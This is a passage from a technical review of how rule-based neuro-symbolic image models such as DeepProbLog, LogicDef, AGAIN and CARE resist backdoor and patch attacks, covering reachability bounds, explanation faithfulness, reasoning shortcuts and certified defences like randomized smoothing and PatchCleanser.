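|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | about 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.801 |
| 24 | about 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.807 |
| 81 | about 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.801 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.599 |

13 is protected because it is not a product of two single digits. Corallo and colleagues attribute the result for 13 to its being prime, but 5 is also prime, and the program derives it from 5 × 1.

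The figures for the ordinary network are averages over five runs that varied widely. The spread suggests that, for every target except 0, the backdoor worked almost perfectly in three or four runs and failed in the rest. A successful backdoor could therefore make the ordinary network output 13 nearly every time, whereas no backdoor could make DeepProbLog output it.

The scores also seem to include cases in which the target was already the correct answer, although the paper's definition excludes them. An attack called FTrojan, which failed on this task, still scored 0.190 for target 0 and 0.038 for target 24. These are almost exactly the shares of problems whose correct answers are 0 and 24:

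1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 4/100 = 0.04

This hardly affects the contrast between 0, 24 and 13 under BadNet. It matters more in a second task, where the program adds the digits. BadNet scored 0.098 for target 9 in that task, but 9 is the correct answer to one problem in ten anyway. DeepProbLog's low scores on addition still show strong protection, since the ordinary network gave the BadNet attacker's chosen answer in more than 99% of cases.

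These tasks don't require the assumption that the trigger always induces the same concept. The known digit was 3 in about 14% of BadNet's successes with target 24, 4 in 33%, 6 in 37% and 8 in 14%. The trigger must therefore have made the network read different digits in different images or runs. Overall success still stayed at about one in ten, because the network receives only the image and cannot match its reading to the known digit, so each reading succeeds only about a tenth of the time.

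### Choosing compatible clothing

The third task allows many more false outputs. The network identifies an item of clothing, and the context is the type of a second item. The program accepts the network's label only if the two items suit the same season and belong to different parts of the body. A bag suits every season and conflicts only with another bag, so the program accepts the label "bag" in nine of the ten contexts.

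BadNet made DeepProbLog output "bag" in 81.6% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary network. The attack almost always worked when the second item was one of the nine other types, but never when it was a bag. The success rate was below 90% because bags were the second item in about 18% of the test cases.

The bound depends on these frequencies. T-shirts fit four of the ten contexts, so an attacker who assumed all contexts were equally common would estimate a reachability of 0.4. But those four contexts made up about 59% of the test cases, and BadNet succeeded in 58.8%. The simplified estimate, which Corallo and colleagues suggest for attackers without access to the data, is therefore not an upper limit.

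### When all the evidence comes from the attacked image

In the first three tasks, the context is reliable because the attacker cannot change it. The fourth task has no such context. The network extracts 21 yes-or-no facts from a traffic scene, such as whether there is an obstacle, and the program uses them to choose driving actions. Because an attacker may be able to influence all 21 facts, the definition of reachability reduces to:

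R(t) = 1 if some set of facts z gives K(z) = t, and 0 otherwise

A value of 1 provides no protection. It shows only that the program permits the target, without measuring how hard it is to make the network output the necessary facts. The BadNet results follow this division:

| Target action | Reachability | Success against DeepProbLog | Success against the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
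| Stop | 1 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| No action | 1 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Forward and stop | 0 | 0.000 | 0.997 |

The program blocked the contradictory command completely but hardly affected the others. "No action" never occurs in the original training data, yet the attack could produce it because no rule forbids it. A false "forward" is far more dangerous than a contradictory command, which the car could reject.

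Rules gave less protection when the attacker accepted any wrong answer. For these untargeted attacks, the researchers replaced the answer to each altered training example with the next one on the list. BadNet's success rates were:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.926 | 0.984 |
| Multiplication | 0.516 | 0.798 |
| Clothing | 0.783 | 0.997 |
| Driving | 0.957 | 0.946 |

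In the addition task, the network can add one to every answer by reading each digit as one higher, which is mostly consistent with the program. In the multiplication task, some false answers are impossible to produce, such as when the known digit is 5 and the correct answer is 15, because no digit multiplied by 5 gives 16. This probably explains the lower success rate on multiplication better than the researchers' suggestion that the task has many possible answers.

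The rules did not stop the network from learning the trigger. When Corallo and colleagues plotted its internal features, images with the trigger formed a separate group even when the attacker had altered only 1% of the training images. The program protected against the attack because it could not derive the target from the resulting concept. The researchers warn that an attacker who could falsify both the concept labels and the answers might bypass this protection. Even without an attacker, a network can learn wrong concepts that satisfy the program, a problem known as reasoning shortcuts.

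### From backdoors to attacks on a finished model

Corallo and colleagues tested only attacks during training, so applying their results to adversarial examples against a finished model is an inference. Part of the argument applies directly to both kinds of attack, because no change to the image can produce an output that the program cannot derive from any concept.

The numerical bound does not carry over as easily. A backdoor trigger has to work in many contexts, but someone who attacks a single image may know its context and choose the concept to match. The relevant quantity is then the share of contexts in which at least one concept leads to the target:

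Pr_c[ K(z, c) = t for some z ]

If all known digits are equally common, the two measures are:

| Task and target | One concept for every context | Best concept for each context |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition, 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Addition, 13 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

DeepProbLog could therefore lose its strong protection on addition. For any known digit, some other digit gives a sum of 9, and the attacker only has to make the network read that digit. The attack's success would still depend on how easily a small change can make the network read one handwritten digit as another.

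The same reasoning applies only loosely to LogicDef. A patch cannot change relations annotated by people, so they resemble a reliable context. But an attacker who can see the picture can choose a false label that fits those relations, such as "truck" for a car. When a scene graph generator predicts the relations from the attacked image, this is closer to the driving task, although a patch on one object may not control all the evidence.

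LogicDef also lacks the strict rule that makes a reachability of zero meaningful. It does not require a label to be derived, so even labelling a train "cat" would break no rule if the train had no relations.

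## Whether the explanations can be trusted under attack

When LogicDef overrules a classifier, it can show the user a reason, for example that an object is an airplane because it has an engine. The reason is readable if a person can understand the rule, faithful if the rule determined the output, and true if the picture contains the objects and relations the rule relies on. Yang and colleagues argue mainly that their rules are readable, but an attack is more likely to make an explanation unfaithful or false than unreadable.

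### Testing the engine rule

Yang and colleagues show an airplane with a patch on it and explain the correct label with the engine rule, which has a confidence of 0.94, and a rule that anything with a wing is an airplane, which has a confidence of 0.90. These rules are easy to read but could mislead a user in two ways. First, Yang and colleagues describe them as "if and only if" statements, which would mean that an object without an engine is not an airplane. In the correction formula, however, a rule that does not fire has no effect. Second, the 0.94 is the rule's precision on other pictures, but a user may take it for the probability that this object is an airplane. The formula turns it into a multiplier of e^(20 × 0.94), or about 146 million.

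The engine rule is a partly faithful explanation. It enters the calculation directly, rather than being made up afterwards to justify the label. But it may not have been decisive, because without it the wing rule would still multiply the probability of "airplane" by 66 million, and the label would probably stay the same.

The class filter is a bigger problem, because it removes all but 15 labels before any rule applies, and the published explanations do not show this step. Suppose a train has a visible engine, and rules with a total confidence of 1.2 support "train". The rules favour "train" over "airplane" by a factor of about 180. If a patch has pushed "train" off the list of 15, LogicDef may still output "airplane" and explain that the object has an engine. That is true, and the rule did fire, but the explanation omits that "train" was rejected because of the filter. A more faithful explanation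 would list the labels that the filter removed and any rules that supported them.

The explanation may also be false. The classifier that supplies the label "engine" is often wrong even on clean images, and if a generator supplies the relation "has", an attacker can target that generator. LogicDef could therefore cite an engine that is not in the image. A user could check by looking at the box marked "engine", but few would do this for thousands of images.

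Yang and colleagues call LogicDef "highly interpretable", but their paper reports no user study. Its evidence is two worked examples, the airplane and a building, and the defence succeeds in both. A user study would need to include wrong explanations, because a clear but false reason could make people accept more wrong labels. It would also need to measure whether people who see the rules accept fewer wrong labels than people who see only the label.

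### Correcting the explanation instead of the label

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the label. *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents AGAIN, a system designed for this case. AGAIN is based on a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts, such as "fur" or "wings", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The concepts serve as the explanation. In the paper's example, an attacked network still outputs "dog" but lists wings and plumage as the reasons.

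AGAIN puts its rules into a factor graph, as KEMLP does. Each rule states either that two things occur together or that they exclude each other, and it links a concept to a category or to another concept. Let ψᵢ be 1 if the explanation satisfies rule i and 0 if it breaks it, and let wᵢ be the weight of the rule, between 0 and 1. The probability of a set of concepts, given the predicted category, is:

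P(concepts | category) ∝ exp( Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ )

AGAIN accepts an explanation if its probability is more than 0.9 times that of the best possible explanation for the category. Because −log 0.9 is about 0.105, the explanation's total weight must be within 0.105 of the best possible total. Breaking a single rule with a weight of 0.2 therefore triggers a correction, unless every explanation for that category must break a rule of similar weight.

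The following rules and weights are invented for the dog example:

| Rule | Weight | Attacked: fur, wings, feathers | Corrected: fur only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 0.9 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Dogs have no wings | 0.8 | broken | satisfied |
| Dogs have no feathers | 0.8 | broken | satisfied |
| Wings and feathers occur together | 0.7 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Total weight satisfied | | 1.6 | 3.2 |

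The attacked explanation is e^−1.6, or about 0.2, times as probable as the best one, so AGAIN rejects it. For each broken rule, AGAIN tries switching the concepts involved on or off and keeps the change that most increases the total weight. Switching off either "wings" or "feathers" alone gains 0.8 and loses 0.7, because the two no longer match. AGAIN then makes all the selected changes together, which satisfies every rule, and predicts the category again from the corrected concepts.

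Li and colleagues tested AGAIN on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, on the health records of 17,289 patients, and on artificial images made of four handwritten digits. The factor graph for the birds contained 15,063 rules. The attacks removed relevant concepts and added irrelevant ones while keeping the category the same. On the birds and the health records, AGAIN flagged at least 97% of attacked explanations and let about the same share of unaltered ones pass. The table shows results for the birds under the strongest attack, of a kind that the adversarially trained model had not seen in training:

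| System | Rule score, no attack | Rule score, attacked | Correct concepts, no attack | Correct concepts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with adversarial training | 93.4 | 39.7 | 97.6% | 80.4% |
| Melacci and colleagues' system, adapted | 96.2 | 73.7 | 98.2% | 80.3% |
| C-HMCNN, with rules between concepts only | 96.5 | 85.0 | 98.1% | 83.5% |
| AGAIN | 96.3 | 92.1 | 97.5% | 93.9% |

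The rule score measures how well an explanation satisfies the rules in the factor graph. AGAIN changes explanations to satisfy those rules, so a high score is almost guaranteed. The share of correct concepts is better evidence, because it compares the explanation with annotations. Under attack, AGAIN got about 7 of the 112 concepts wrong, compared with 22 for the adversarially trained model. It also had the highest share of correct concepts on the health records (93.2%, against 85.1% for the next best system) and on the digits (96.8% against 92.8%).

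These results depend on the assumption that the attack does not change the category. If an attacker makes the network label a bird "dog", the true concepts "wings" and "feathers" break the rules, and AGAIN removes them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong category leads to wrong corrections. This problem can arise even without such an attack, because the network identified only about 60% of the birds correctly. Most concepts were still right, perhaps because similar species share many features.

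The assumption also limits what we can learn from the corrected explanation. A program that listed the usual features of the predicted species without using the picture would also score well on the rules. Li and colleagues did not compare AGAIN with such a program, so it is unclear how much of the corrected explanation comes from the picture. They also did not design their attacks to take the factor graph into account. An adaptive attacker could search for false concepts that satisfy the rules, or change the category and the concepts together.

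AGAIN assumes the category is correct and uses it to repair the evidence, while LogicDef does the reverse. Neither approach works if the attacker controls both the category and the evidence.

### Attacks Meet Interpretability

An earlier defence tried to detect attacks by checking whether a network relied on features that people recognise. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied VGG-Face, a network that identifies people from photographs. They reasoned that the network identifies an unaltered face by its eyes, nose and mouth, while an adversarial example works through features that people cannot perceive.

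The AmI system first looks for the neurons that respond to each part of the face. To find those for the nose, its developers pasted other people's noses into a photograph and noted which neurons changed. They then pasted the original nose into other faces and noted which neurons stayed nearly the same. Neurons that passed both tests counted as nose neurons. AmI then builds a second version of the network in which the neurons for facial features are stronger and the others weaker. If the two versions identify different people, AmI reports an attack.

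Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples across seven kinds of attack, with false alarms on 9.9% of unaltered images. An existing detector caught 55%, with false alarms on 23.3%. The chosen neurons also seemed meaningful, since a small classifier using only these neurons correctly determined whether a given feature was present for 93.5% to 99% of test images from the main collection.

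Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. The untargeted attacks tested changed no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AmI detected 0% of them, which is lower than the rate at which it wrongly flagged ordinary photographs.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defended the idea in part. They also measured 0% detection with AmI's default settings, but after they changed how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons, it detected all the images that had previously escaped. They did not report how many unaltered photographs the new setting would flag, and they did not design a new attack against it. They could match AmI's original results only by using different settings for different attacks, which a defender cannot do without knowing which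 attack is coming. With the default settings, AmI detected 19% of one set of patch attacks, compared with the published 97%.

Carlini's result on AmI shows that a defence can use features with a clear human meaning and still miss every attack in a test. It also weakens the argument that rules are robust because they resemble human reasoning. LogicDef's rules resemble human reasoning too, but its class filter and object labels still depend on the attacked network. The result does not show that LogicDef fails, because AmI has no logic rules and takes all its evidence from inside the attacked network, while LogicDef can also use outside evidence, such as annotated relations.

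### Reasoning shortcuts

An explanation can be false even if nobody has attacked the system. One cause is a reasoning shortcut, in which a neuro-symbolic model satisfies every rule using concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies how such shortcuts arise.

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Its network learns only from pictures labelled "stop" or "go", so it could classify every pedestrian as a red light and the car would still stop whenever it should. But the explanation "red light" would be false whenever there is only a pedestrian. This error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency.

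Marconato and colleagues proved a formula for the number of such solutions. It assumes that each picture determines its true concepts g, and that these determine the correct output K(g). A mapping α describes which concepts the network reports for each true combination. The number of mappings that always give the correct output is:

Σ_α 1( K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training data )

The car example has four combinations: neither hazard, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. The network must label the first correctly, because it is the only one that allows the car to go. It can label each of the other three as any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. More pictures do not help, because the training data already include every combination.

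The researchers also found shortcuts in practice. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair. Among the models that learned to add accurately, 83% to 100% had learned wrong digits, depending on the kind. This fell to 0% when they made the models read each digit separately. The same restriction would leave only the correct mapping in the car example, because the network could no longer use a pedestrian to decide whether there is a red light.

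Reading digits separately did not ensure that a model identified them correctly when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but only 0.2 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.) On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts behind them. Training it directly on annotated concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

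Checking a large system for reasoning shortcuts can be difficult. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

LogicDef is less exposed to this problem because its classifier learns from objects that people have labelled, so "engine" has a meaning outside the rules. Its false explanations are more likely to come from ordinary errors and attacks. The risk is greater in systems like DeepProbLog that learn concepts only from final answers. Corallo and colleagues warn that an attacker could in theory exploit shortcuts to corrupt such a system's concepts while its outputs still seem to follow the rules.

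### Inspecting and repairing the rules

Readable rules are useful even when an explanation is wrong, because they help people find the error. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, note that users can inspect the concepts and reasoning steps, trace an output back to them, and potentially correct the system. This works properly only if the concepts mean what their names suggest.

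If LogicDef labels a train "airplane" because it detects an engine, a user can check the marked place in the image. If an engine is there, the rule is too broad. If not, the scene graph is wrong. A user who saw only the label "airplane" could not tell which mistake had occurred.

A developer can also repair a rule without retraining the classifier. Lowering the engine rule's confidence from 0.94 to 0.5 would not be enough, since the rule would still multiply the probability of "airplane" by about 22,000. Deleting the rule would work better, and requiring both an engine and a wing would be better still, but the developer would have to extend LogicDef to do this because its single-path rules cannot combine the two conditions.

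People can check the rules only if there are few enough to read. One person could check LogicDef's 297 ConceptNet rules in a day and would probably notice a faulty one, such as a rule that treats anything with a tail as a cat. Checking the 15,063 rules in AGAIN's bird graph would take far longer and require an expert on birds. An attacker can also read the rules and look for the same flaws.

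## What can be proved about models that reason with rules

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Each certificate applies to one image. If the proof fails for an image, a successful attack may or may not exist.

For a model M, an image x with true label c(x), and a permitted set of changes Δ, a certificate can prove either of two criteria from the earlier comparison:

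Stable: M(x + δ) = M(x) for every δ in Δ

Correct: M(x + δ) = c(x) for every δ in Δ

A proof of stability also proves correctness only if M(x) matches the true label. If M(x) matches the original classifier's output f(x), the same proof shows that the model meets the matching requirement on this image, even against adaptive attacks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's probability p for an image with its average over many noisy copies:

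g(x) = E[ p(x + ξ) ], where ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ

A small change to the image hardly affects this average, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered image look much alike. The method uses an ℓ2 limit, under which the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes is at most C. For every such change:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(g(x)) − C/σ ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + C/σ )

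Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose g(x) is 0.80, and σ and C are both 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84. Subtracting 1 gives −0.16, and Φ(−0.16) is 0.44. Adding 1 instead gives 1.84, and Φ(1.84) is 0.97. So no permitted attack can move the probability below 0.44 or above 0.97.

More noise narrows this range but makes the objects harder to recognise. A computer also has to estimate the average from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%.

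These limits are far too small for patches. The largest in the experiments below is an ℓ2 change of 2.4. If colour values range from 0 to 1, repainting one black pixel white changes three values by 1, which is an ℓ2 change of √3, or about 1.7. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can cause a change of about 55.

### Carrying the bounds through the rules

*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing to a system with rules. Separate networks, called sensors, each estimate the probability that one predicate is true. A Markov logic network then weights every combination of true and false predicates by the sensors' probabilities and by a factor of e^w for each satisfied rule, where w is the rule's weight. A label's probability is the share of the total weight from combinations in which the label is true.

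Take two predicates, "stop sign" with probability p and "has the word STOP" with probability q, and the rule that anything with the word is a stop sign:

| Stop sign | Has the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | p · q · e^w |
| true | false | p · (1 − q) · e^w |
| false | false | (1 − p) · (1 − q) · e^w |
| false | true | (1 − p) · q |

Only the last combination breaks the rule. Dividing the first two weights by the total gives:

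P(stop sign) = p / [ p + (1 − p)(1 − q + q·e^−w) ]

Suppose p is 0.80, q is 0.95 and w is 3. Without an attack, the system gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.98. With σ = C = 0.5, smoothing guarantees only that p stays above 0.44 and q above 0.74. The limit on p is below one half, so it would not certify the label by itself. The formula increases with both p and q, so its lowest value is at the two lower limits. That value is 0.72, which is above one half, so the label can be certified when the rule is used.

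The same rule can also remove a certificate. For a speed limit sign with p = q = 0.12, an attack can raise each value to at most 0.43. The classifier alone would still provably reject "stop sign", but the formula allows a probability of 0.56. Another rule, that stop signs must be octagonal, could correct this.

The calculation allows for an attacker who pushes both sensors to their worst values at once, so, unlike KEMLP's guarantee, it does not require the models' errors to be independent.

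With more predicates, the calculation quickly becomes difficult. 25 yes-or-no predicates already have about 34 million combinations. Yang, Zhao and colleagues proved that checking whether the output can move by more than a given amount is at least as hard as calculating the output itself. For general Markov logic networks, the check is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No efficient method is known for such problems.

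They therefore assumed that a program can calculate the total weights, and looked for a bound instead of the exact worst case. Let Z₁ be the weight of the combinations in which the label is true, Z₂ the weight of all combinations, and uᵢ the change in the log-odds of sensor i. Then, for any numbers λᵢ:

log P ≤ max over u of [ log Z₁(u) + Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ ] − min over u of [ log Z₂(u) + Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ ]

A real attack has the same u in both brackets, so the added terms cancel and the bound holds. If each λᵢ is at least 0 or at most −1, both extremes lie at the ends of the sensors' ranges, so the program only has to check those ends. It then tries different values of λ to find the tightest bound. A similar formula gives the lower bound.

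The theory bounds how far the output probability moves, which is a form of stability. In the experiments, an image counted as certified only if the true label's probability provably stayed above one half, so the results measure correctness. The system had 12 types of German road sign and 13 attribute detectors. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, using the best noise level for each entry:

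| ℓ2 limit | Smoothing alone | Smoothing with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| 0.25 | 88.4 | 91.0 |
| 0.50 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| 1.00 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

The rules helped at every limit, but the gain shrank from 5.2 points to 0.8. The network without rules also had no information about attributes, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels.

The paper also reports much larger gains at unsuitable noise levels. With σ = 0.12 and a limit of 0.50, smoothing alone certified no images, while the system with rules certified 73.2%. This result is hard to reconcile with the smoothing bound. If an attack can move every sensor to one half, any two images of different signs share a possible set of sensor outputs. The rules assign only one answer to that set, so they cannot certify both signs. Certifying 73.2% would require much tighter bounds for the attribute detectors than for the main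 classifier.

### CARE

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, avoided carrying bounds through the rules. They trained a graph neural network to approximate the Markov logic network, then smoothed the whole system. The computer adds noise to the image, runs the sensors and the graph network, and records the final label. After many repetitions, the most frequent label wins. If it appears in a share p_A of the runs and the runner-up in a share p_B, no attack can change the result within an ℓ2 distance of:

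R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

With σ = 1, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, R is about 1.64. This certificate proves that the label is stable, and certified accuracy is the share of images whose label is both stable and correct.

Because the graph network's running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules, CARE could use 163 predicates and 1,590 rules on a dataset of 50 animal species. An exact calculation could involve up to 2¹⁶³ combinations. The rules record, for example, that a raccoon is grey and furry. The researchers certified 500 images, with these results in percent:

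| Method | No attack | ℓ2 limit 1.0 | ℓ2 limit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 84.0 | 46.2 | 22.8 |
| One network also trained on the attributes | 79.8 | 49.4 | 34.0 |
| Best competing method | 84.2 | 56.8 | 36.0 |
| CARE | 96.6 | 78.2 | 61.8 |

The second row suggests that attribute labels alone do not explain CARE's advantage. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the rules, because CARE trains separate sensor networks while the method in that row shares a single one, and because CARE's graph network learns from the true labels as well as the rules.

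Gains varied greatly between datasets. For images of five-letter words from a list of 50, certified accuracy at a limit of 0.5 rose from 24.8% to 73.6%. For German road signs at a limit of 0.4, it rose only from 83.3% to 84.4%. Because the word list is short, the correct letters in a word can often reveal a wrong one.

CARE's certificate covers the label that the graph network outputs. It does not prove that this label obeys the rules, since the network only approximates them.

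### Neural probabilistic circuits

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, by Chen and Zhao, analyses a model in two parts. A neural network estimates the probability of each attribute, such as a sign's colour or shape. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products learned from data, then gives the probability of each label for every combination of attributes. With K attributes a₁ to a_K:

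P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | a) · Πₖ P(aₖ | x)

The main theorem measures changes in probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the attributes are independent given the image, the average worst-case change in the label probabilities is at most the sum of the average worst-case changes for the attributes.

The same inequality holds for each image. If an attack can move the probabilities for colour, shape and symbol by at most 0.05 each, the label probabilities move by at most 0.15. The leading label then cannot change if it is more than 0.30 ahead of the next one. This would prove stability, but it needs a certified bound for each attribute, which Chen and Zhao did not calculate.

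They conclude that the model's robustness depends only on the attribute network, but the theorem supports only the narrower claim that the circuit cannot make the bound worse. For example, a circuit that gave every image the same label probabilities would be perfectly stable even with a very fragile attribute network.

LogicDef has no comparable guarantee. The neural probabilistic circuit weighs every combination of attributes by its probability, so a slight change in the probabilities changes the output only slightly. LogicDef's scene graph records each relation as present or absent, so a slight change can remove a relation and, with it, a factor of 66 million.

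Chen and Zhao also propose a modified model, RNPC, which works like an error-correcting code. If the attribute combinations for any two classes differ in at least three attributes, a combination with one error is still closest to the correct class, so RNPC counts it towards that class. If they differ in at least d attributes, RNPC can tolerate up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors.

A second theorem is meant to show that RNPC is more robust. It assumes that no permitted change can multiply or divide any attribute probability by more than e^ε. With α = e^(Kε) − 1, the stated bounds on the change in label probabilities are:

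Original model: α × (number of attribute combinations) / 2

RNPC: α

The original model's bound is needlessly loose. Under the same assumption, the probability of each combination changes by at most α times its original value. The original probabilities add up to 1, so the total variation distance is at most α/2, which is below RNPC's bound. The theorem therefore does not show that RNPC has an advantage.

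Experiments provide better evidence. Chen and Zhao compared RNPC with the original model on images of five handwritten digits, using only combinations that differ in at least five places. When an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.11 targeted one digit, the original model's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. On traffic signs, the two models did about equally well, because an attack on one attribute also disturbed others. These figures come from attacks on the attributes, not from proofs, and an attack aimed directly at the final label might do more damage.

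### Verifying networks and logic together

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds without adding noise. The method first turns the logic into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. It then calculates the range of possible results at each step of the neural networks and the circuit, starting from the range of permitted pixel values.

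One of their examples has two rules for a car: brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and either brake or accelerate. The probability that both rules hold is:

P = (1 − car)(1 − red) · accelerate + brake

Suppose an attack can raise "car" and "red" to at most 0.2 each, move "accelerate" between 0.7 and 0.9, and move "brake" between 0.1 and 0.3. The method combines the worst values to get 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.548, which is above one half, so the certificate holds. This bound is valid but loose, because the method does not account for the fact that "accelerate" and "brake" must add up to 1 and so cannot both be at their lowest. The true minimum is 0.676.

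Finding the exact minimum can require checking every combination of the network outputs' upper and lower limits, which is 2ⁿ combinations for n outputs. Checking each combination requires solving a hard counting problem. Manginas and colleagues classify the whole task as NP^#P-hard, and as NP-hard even after the logic has been converted into a circuit.

With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, the looser method certified the correct sum for 90.6% of pairs of handwritten digits and 76.7% of groups of five. An exact calculation of the logic part certified 78.3% of the groups of five, only 1.6 percentage points more. At a limit of 0.01, the exact calculation could not finish a single group of five within 72 hours.

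The driving test used two larger networks, one to detect red lights and cars and one to choose the action. The method certified 96.8% of images at a limit of 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Looser bounds can fail to certify safe images too, so the result at 0.001 does not mean that attacks succeeded.

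The driving certificate proves that the detected objects and the chosen action continue to satisfy the rules, but it doesn't prove that the label is stable or correct either. For example, if an attack hides a red light from the detector and makes the other network choose "accelerate", both rules still hold.

### Certified defences against patches

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies labels against any single square patch up to a given size, anywhere in the image. The method works with any classifier and uses no rules. It places masks over the image so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. For a patch p pixels wide and mask positions s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

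Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a picture of a train as "cat". PatchCleanser first classifies the picture with each mask in turn, and if all the results agree, it outputs that label. Here they disagree, because the mask over the patch restores "train". PatchCleanser then takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask. When the first mask hides the patch, every second mask still gives "train", so PatchCleanser outputs "train". A minority label caused by the patch is rejected, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the result. If every minority label is rejected, PatchCleanser outputs the majority label.

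By the theorem, this procedure always outputs the correct label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%.

PatchCleanser's proof holds whether or not the label is correct. If every pair of masks on the clean image gives the original classifier's label f(x), PatchCleanser provably outputs f(x) under every permitted patch. It can therefore certify the matching requirement for individual images without labels.

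Larger patches are much harder to certify against. LogicDef's experiment may have used patches as large as 100 × 100 pixels. For a patch of that size on a 224 × 224 image, with six mask positions along each side, each mask would have to be 120 pixels wide, and two masks could hide 57% of the image.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest of the recent figures considered here, 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch. It uses one round of masks, placed so that several of them hide any patch. The theorems prove this coverage, which does not by itself guarantee the correct label. If the predictions disagree, CertMask outputs a label that appears exactly k times, where k is the intended number of masks over the patch, or the majority label if there is none. If the correct label is "train", and a patch left that prediction on one masked picture besides the k that hide it but produced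 "cat" on the rest, "train" would get k + 1 votes and the majority label "cat" could win. Unless a further argument rules this out, the 75.5% is not a proven lower limit on accuracy.

Certified detection offers a weaker guarantee, which is that the system will raise an alarm if an attack changes the label. HiCert, from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), reaches 73.6% on ImageNet for a 2% patch. This figure is not directly comparable with PatchCleanser's, because an attacker may be able to trigger alarms constantly.

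PatchCleanser's check also has to start from a clean image, while a user may receive one that already has a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the check always fails on a successfully attacked version of a certified image, because masking changes the predicted label. MRCert applies up to four masks and treats clean and patched images differently. If an attacked image passes, its certificate guarantees that the output is the label for the clean image, provided there is at most one patch of the stated size. MRCert gave this guarantee for 35.1% of attacked ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide, which covers about 0.5% of a standard 224 × 224 image.

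### What a proof for LogicDef would need

Let T_c(G) be the total confidence of the rules that support label c in scene graph G. LogicDef's correction formula outputs label y if, for every other label c:

T_y(G) − T_c(G) > (1/π) · log[ f(c) / f(y) ]

A certificate would have to prove this for every graph and every set of classifier probabilities that an attack can produce, and also prove that the filter keeps y among its 15 labels. The proof needs a bound on which relations and object labels an attack can change, because a single changed relation can reverse the result. The LogicDef paper does not provide such a bound.

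Part of the problem is easy when people annotate the relations, because a patch on the train can't change those relations or the labels of objects whose boxes it misses. If a system used only this evidence and ignored the classifier's output for the train, the label it gave the train would provably stay the same under any such patch. That label might still be wrong, as labels inferred this way were for about half of the objects in Yang and Song's test.

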